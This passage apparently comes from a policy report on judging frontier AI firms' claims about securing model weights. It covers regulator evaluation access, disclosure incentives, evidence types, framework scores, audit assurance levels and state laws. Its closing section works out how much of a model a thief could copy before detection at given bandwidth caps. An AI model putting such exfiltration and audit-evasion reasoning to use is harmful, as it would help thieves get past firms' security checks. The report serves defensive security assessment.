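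Testing the models themselves could create more serious risks. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can request access to its weights and hosting infrastructure, and can ask for as much access as the firm's own employees have. It can also require the firm to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, because a firm that could watch the tests might adapt its model to pass them. But the firm would also need those logs to notice an intruder using an evaluator's account.

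Under the regulation, the Commission's access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the firm has to disable logging only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. For most tests, the Commission could use an interface that returns answers but cannot export weights. If it needs more access, an independent party could keep the logs and open them only if there were signs of a break-in. This would keep the tests hidden from the firm while preserving a record for investigators.

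### Do inquiries punish firms that disclose?

Officials know about many of the incidents because the companies reported them. Commission officials said in a Reuters report, carried by Euronext on 31 July, that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before making them public. A few months later, both companies faced an FTC investigation and possible proceedings in Europe. A firm that never searched its records would have had nothing to report and might have avoided this attention.

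Other companies could decide it is safer not to look for threats. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar worry, that reporting duties will discourage firms from sharing information.

The usual reply is that EU law already requires companies to report serious incidents, so they deserve no special reward for doing so. Hugging Face also detected the attack on its systems and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping the incident secret. The Commission needed more details to judge how serious the incidents were and whether the companies had fixed their causes, and asking for those details is not a penalty.

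This reply fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed the intrusions, so those cases might never have become known if Anthropic had not searched for them. It is also unclear whether the duty to report covers incidents during tests. If it does not, Anthropic volunteered information it could legally have withheld.

The Commission's choice of companies adds to the problem. Virkkunen named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the November questions, though she acknowledged that other firms had also had incidents, and Meta and Google have confirmed theirs. The Commission could make disclosure less risky by asking every developer of the most capable models the same questions, including how many test records it has searched and what it found. A firm that had not searched its records would then have to say so. The Commission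 could also reduce fines for companies that report problems promptly, and reserve the largest fines for those that ignore warnings or give misleading answers.

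## Judging whether a firm's security claims hold

Investors, insurers, customers and regulators have to decide how far to trust a frontier firm's claims about its security. They can rarely test the defences themselves, and most of the evidence comes from the firm or from people it pays. One way to weigh a piece of evidence is to ask how easily a badly defended firm could have produced it.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a firm could stop a criminal group. If 95% of well-defended firms and 90% of badly defended ones would promise to do so, the firm's promise should raise the estimate only to about 51%. A red-team test is more informative. If the red team fails against 90% of good defences and 40% of poor ones, a failed attack should raise the estimate to 69%, and a successful one should cut it to 14%. These percentages are invented, but a successful attack will often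 change an assessor's estimate more than a failed one.

The table lists six kinds of evidence. The first five run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | What the firm accepts it should do | Whether the firm has done it |
| Description of controls | Whether the design makes sense and what it leaves out | Whether the controls work, or cover every copy of the weights |
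| Certificate | That an assessor found certain controls in certain systems at one time | How secure the other systems are, or whether the standard was demanding enough |
| Red-team result | That a particular route works, and how long staff took to notice | That every other route is closed |
| Independent audit with access | Whether the firm does what it says in the systems the auditor examined | Problems elsewhere, or skilful deception |
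| Record of incidents | Real failures and how the firm responded | Intrusions that nobody noticed |

Incidents are hard to place in this ranking. A confirmed break-in is excellent evidence of a weakness, but a clean record may only mean that the firm isn't looking for break-ins. The assessor should ask how the firm discovered each incident, because an alert from its own monitors is more reassuring than an outside tip, like the one that exposed the contractors' access to Mythos.

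### What firms have put in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of firms' written commitments. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They drew 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on each from 0% to 100%. Definite commitments ("we will") earned more than loose ones ("we may"). One or more researchers drafted the scores, two others checked them, and the team published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

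Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, but a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would still have scored 54%.

Four of the criteria matter most for protecting weights. The table gives the scores of seven large firms.

| Firm | Says how secure a model must be | Makes that goal measurable | Describes its security measures | Shows the measures are enough |
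|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Meta | 75% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 0% | 75% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Meta explained fairly well how secure its models should be but gave almost no detail on how it would achieve that. OpenAI did the opposite. An outsider needs both, because a list of controls is hard to judge without a goal to compare it with. Amazon described its measures best, in nearly three pages that named specific encryption standards.

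The scores for measurable security goals, in the second column, are the most worrying. Only two of the twelve companies, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, scored above zero, and Google DeepMind did so by tying its capability thresholds to RAND's security levels. A goal such as "appropriate security" is too vague for anyone to show that a firm has missed it. A measurable goal might be that ten professional hackers with three months and $1 million fail to copy a dummy file from the server that holds the weights.

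Outside checks were also rare. No company scored above 25% for having outsiders verify that its security measures were sufficient, and none promised to let external evaluators publish their findings without interference.

These scores grade firms' written frameworks rather than their actual security, a limit that Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A firm would score badly if it had excellent private defences but a short framework, or well if it wrote a detailed framework and ignored it. xAI, for instance, released its Grok 4 model without the model card that would have reported its test results, despite a commitment to share them. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that got the highest score (90%) for specifying how secure its models must be. Some scores are out of date because Anthropic has replaced the version of its framework that the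 researchers graded.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a newer and broader rating, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese firms Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index grades six areas, including safety frameworks and governance, but security is not one of them, so Anthropic's C+ does not measure how hard its weights are to steal.

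Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anyone signing a five-year contract has less reason to rely on a security promise that the firm can rewrite next year.

### Estimates of firms' security levels

Firms do not publish their own RAND security levels, so outsiders have only estimates. In May 2025 Thiergart judged that most frontier firms were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few very advanced ones might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. This was a personal estimate without published data behind it, but she was co-leading the SL5 Task Force, then a group of about 40 people from across the industry, so she was better informed than most outsiders.

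The security assessments that Mehta reported in December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3. The two firms may still have made progress over the previous 19 months, because AI has made attackers more capable and a firm has to improve just to stay at the same level. The assessors may also have been stricter than Thiergart.

Anthropic's own account is hard to compare with these estimates because its May 2025 standard left out sophisticated insiders, whom RAND's SL3 should cover. The company could therefore have met its own standard and still fallen short of RAND's.

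A single security level also doesn't show how close a firm is to the next one. A firm that lacks one SL3 measure and a firm that lacks twenty are both below SL3, but the first might reach it within weeks. An assessor learns more from a list of the missing measures and when each is due than from the level.

### What other industries learned about checking

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, studies how the United States enforces security in other industries. It describes seven sets of rules, although its table lists eight: those for chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, classified contracts, defence contractors, cloud services, health records and payment cards.

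Letting organisations vouch for their own security has worked badly in US health care and defence contracting. Under HIPAA, the US law on health records, the government at first relied mainly on organisations' own assessments. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity, until audits in 2019 found that some did not use multi-factor login. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win contracts. These cases raise concerns about frontier AI firms, because most of what the public knows about their security comes from what the firms themselves have written.

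Outside checks can also fail if they are shallow. Payment card companies require merchants to pass automated scans, but researchers found that some scanners missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates.

Detailed rules are clear and easy to enforce, and one security manager told the researchers that such rules were easier to follow. But a cybersecurity expert warned that they can turn security into a "check-the-box" exercise, in which a company does what is on the list and assumes it is safe. Rules can also become outdated. When auditors looked, the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. An AI firm following a list that old would have no defence against distillation.

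The alternative is to set a goal and let each company decide how to meet it. This suits unusual sites better. A university building that stores dangerous chemicals, for example, may need strict locks more than a fence around the campus. But skilled staff then have to judge each company's plan, and regulators often don't have enough of them. The number of HIPAA investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were only 60 for more than a million organisations. This should be less of a problem for AI, because a regulator could inspect a dozen frontier firms thoroughly.

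The rules worked better when someone independent checked compliance and had the power to act on the result. The electricity industry's standards were voluntary until Congress made them enforceable in 2005, after some companies failed to follow them. A nuclear operator can lose its licence. In practice, regulators seldom used their harshest penalties and usually gave companies a deadline to fix problems.

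Mitch and colleagues could not establish which approach produced the best security, because companies publish so little about how well their defences perform. Their findings are mostly about whether companies followed the rules. They offer four options for AI and leave the choice to policymakers:

| Option | Firms it would cover | Expected security | Burden on firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards, with inspections and government penetration tests | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
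| Security approval for firms that sell to federal agencies | Those that want the contracts | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Volunteers | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Volunteers | Low | Low |

They think the first option makes sense for anyone who believes frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and it is the one they rate as able to defend against foreign states. Industry certification would cost firms less, but a certifier that depends on firms volunteering has a reason to keep its standard low so that they don't leave.

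### What an independent audit would involve

An audit of a frontier firm would need far more access than outsiders normally get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", AAL-1 to AAL-4. Unlike RAND's security levels, these describe how sure the auditor is of its conclusions, so an audit at the highest level could still find that a firm is doing very badly.

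| Level | Access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months with one AI system and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months with internal records, several systems and staff from different teams | Negligence; failures of basic security | Problems in systems nobody sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
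| AAL-3 | Years, with access to every model, process and decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with several audit teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

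Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading firms. In January 2026 only AAL-1 was ready to use. They hoped AAL-2 would follow within months and thought the top two levels might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon.

An AAL-1 audit provides very little evidence about the risk of weight theft, because the auditor mainly studies one AI system, and a firm can protect its public service well while leaving its weights or research code exposed. An AAL-2 audit is much better, but it relies on samples. If 40 systems hold copies of the weights and one is badly protected, an auditor who examines ten at random has only a 25% chance of finding it. An assessor worried about a forgotten copy needs AAL-3, at which auditors would directly verify every important part of the firm's information security.

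Firms reasonably object that an auditor who knows all this becomes a target for spies. Brundage and colleagues borrow several answers from other industries. Auditors can work at the firm's offices or on devices the firm supplies and monitors. The firm can divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", who read the other company's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would give an unfair advantage. The public would get a summary, while the board and sometimes a regulator would read the full report.

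Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model inside protected hardware without either side seeing the other's secrets, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. If a firm refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the firm, as financial auditors do.

Independence is harder to arrange. The audited firm usually pays, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The proposal includes disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI firms. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited firm would have to pay. Some of the paper's contributors work at organisations that test AI models, including METR, and those organisations could gain from more auditing. That is a reason to scrutinise the cost estimates,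 but it doesn't weaken the argument about access.

Even a good audit goes out of date when the firm changes. For example, a favourable report from before a firm opened its own data centre does not cover that data centre. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

### What the law makes firms reveal

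California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the firm. A firm may redact details if publishing them would weaken its security, but it has to justify doing so. Stelling and colleagues report that a firm can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

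The law sets no minimum level of security, so a firm takes less legal risk by writing a vague framework than a precise one. The law also requires firms to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and kept quiet about it, the firm would probably not have to report the theft, even if it found out.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to describe protections against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Firms have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

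Both states mainly produce promises and descriptions, the two weakest kinds of evidence. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes a British proposal that would go further. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard that companies judge for themselves whether they have met their own safety thresholds, and that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access. In its November 2026 report, the committee proposed a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could demand independent verification of a firm's safety claims and pause high-risk training and testing. These powers would apply both during development and after release.

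An Australian parliamentary committee similarly proposed that evaluators work inside AI firms with "employee-like access". According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee also recommended barring regulators from penalising a firm using certain information it had to report, though they could still investigate independently. The protection would give firms less reason to avoid looking for incidents. Neither committee's proposal is law.

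### Five questions to ask about one sentence

A typical claim, "We protect our weights with strong access controls," could be true whether 20 people or 2,000 can access the weights. An assessor can ask five questions instead of relying on it. The answers below are invented, but a well-run firm should be able to give similar ones.

| Question | A useful answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Which attackers should the controls stop, and which do they exclude? | Criminal groups and most employees, but not foreign intelligence services or our ten most senior administrators | Read the firm's threat model and the instructions it gave its last red team |
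| How many people and programs can read or copy the weights? | 38 people and 12 programs, down from 95 and 20 a year ago | Watch an engineer produce the list from the live system, then ask several people on it why they need access |
| Where is every copy? | On 14 storage systems, three of them at a cloud partner | Choose some systems that are not on the list and search them for very large files |
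| Can one person copy the weights alone? | No, a second person must approve, but staff bypassed the rule four times last quarter | Have an engineer try it with a dummy file, and read the records of the four exceptions |
| When did outsiders last try to steal the weights, and what happened? | Eight people tried for six weeks in September. Our staff noticed them after nine days, and two of the 11 flaws they found are still open | Read the red team's own report and retest a flaw that the firm says it has fixed |

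Useful answers include the problems a firm has found. A firm that admits to four exceptions and two open flaws is tracking them, while one that reports none may have no records. An answer such as "Access is limited to those who need it" only repeats the original claim. A firm can fairly refuse to name the 38 people with access or say where the storage systems are, but being unable to say how many copies of the model exist is a serious weakness.

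Answers can also be checked against each other. In this example, staff took nine days to notice the intruders. If the firm caps outgoing data at 100 kilobytes a second, a thief could copy about 78 gigabytes in that time, or 4% of a two-terabyte model. A thief who had shrunk the file 16-fold would still need another five days. If the cap is 10 megabytes a second, the thief would have the whole model on the third day, nearly a week before anyone noticed.
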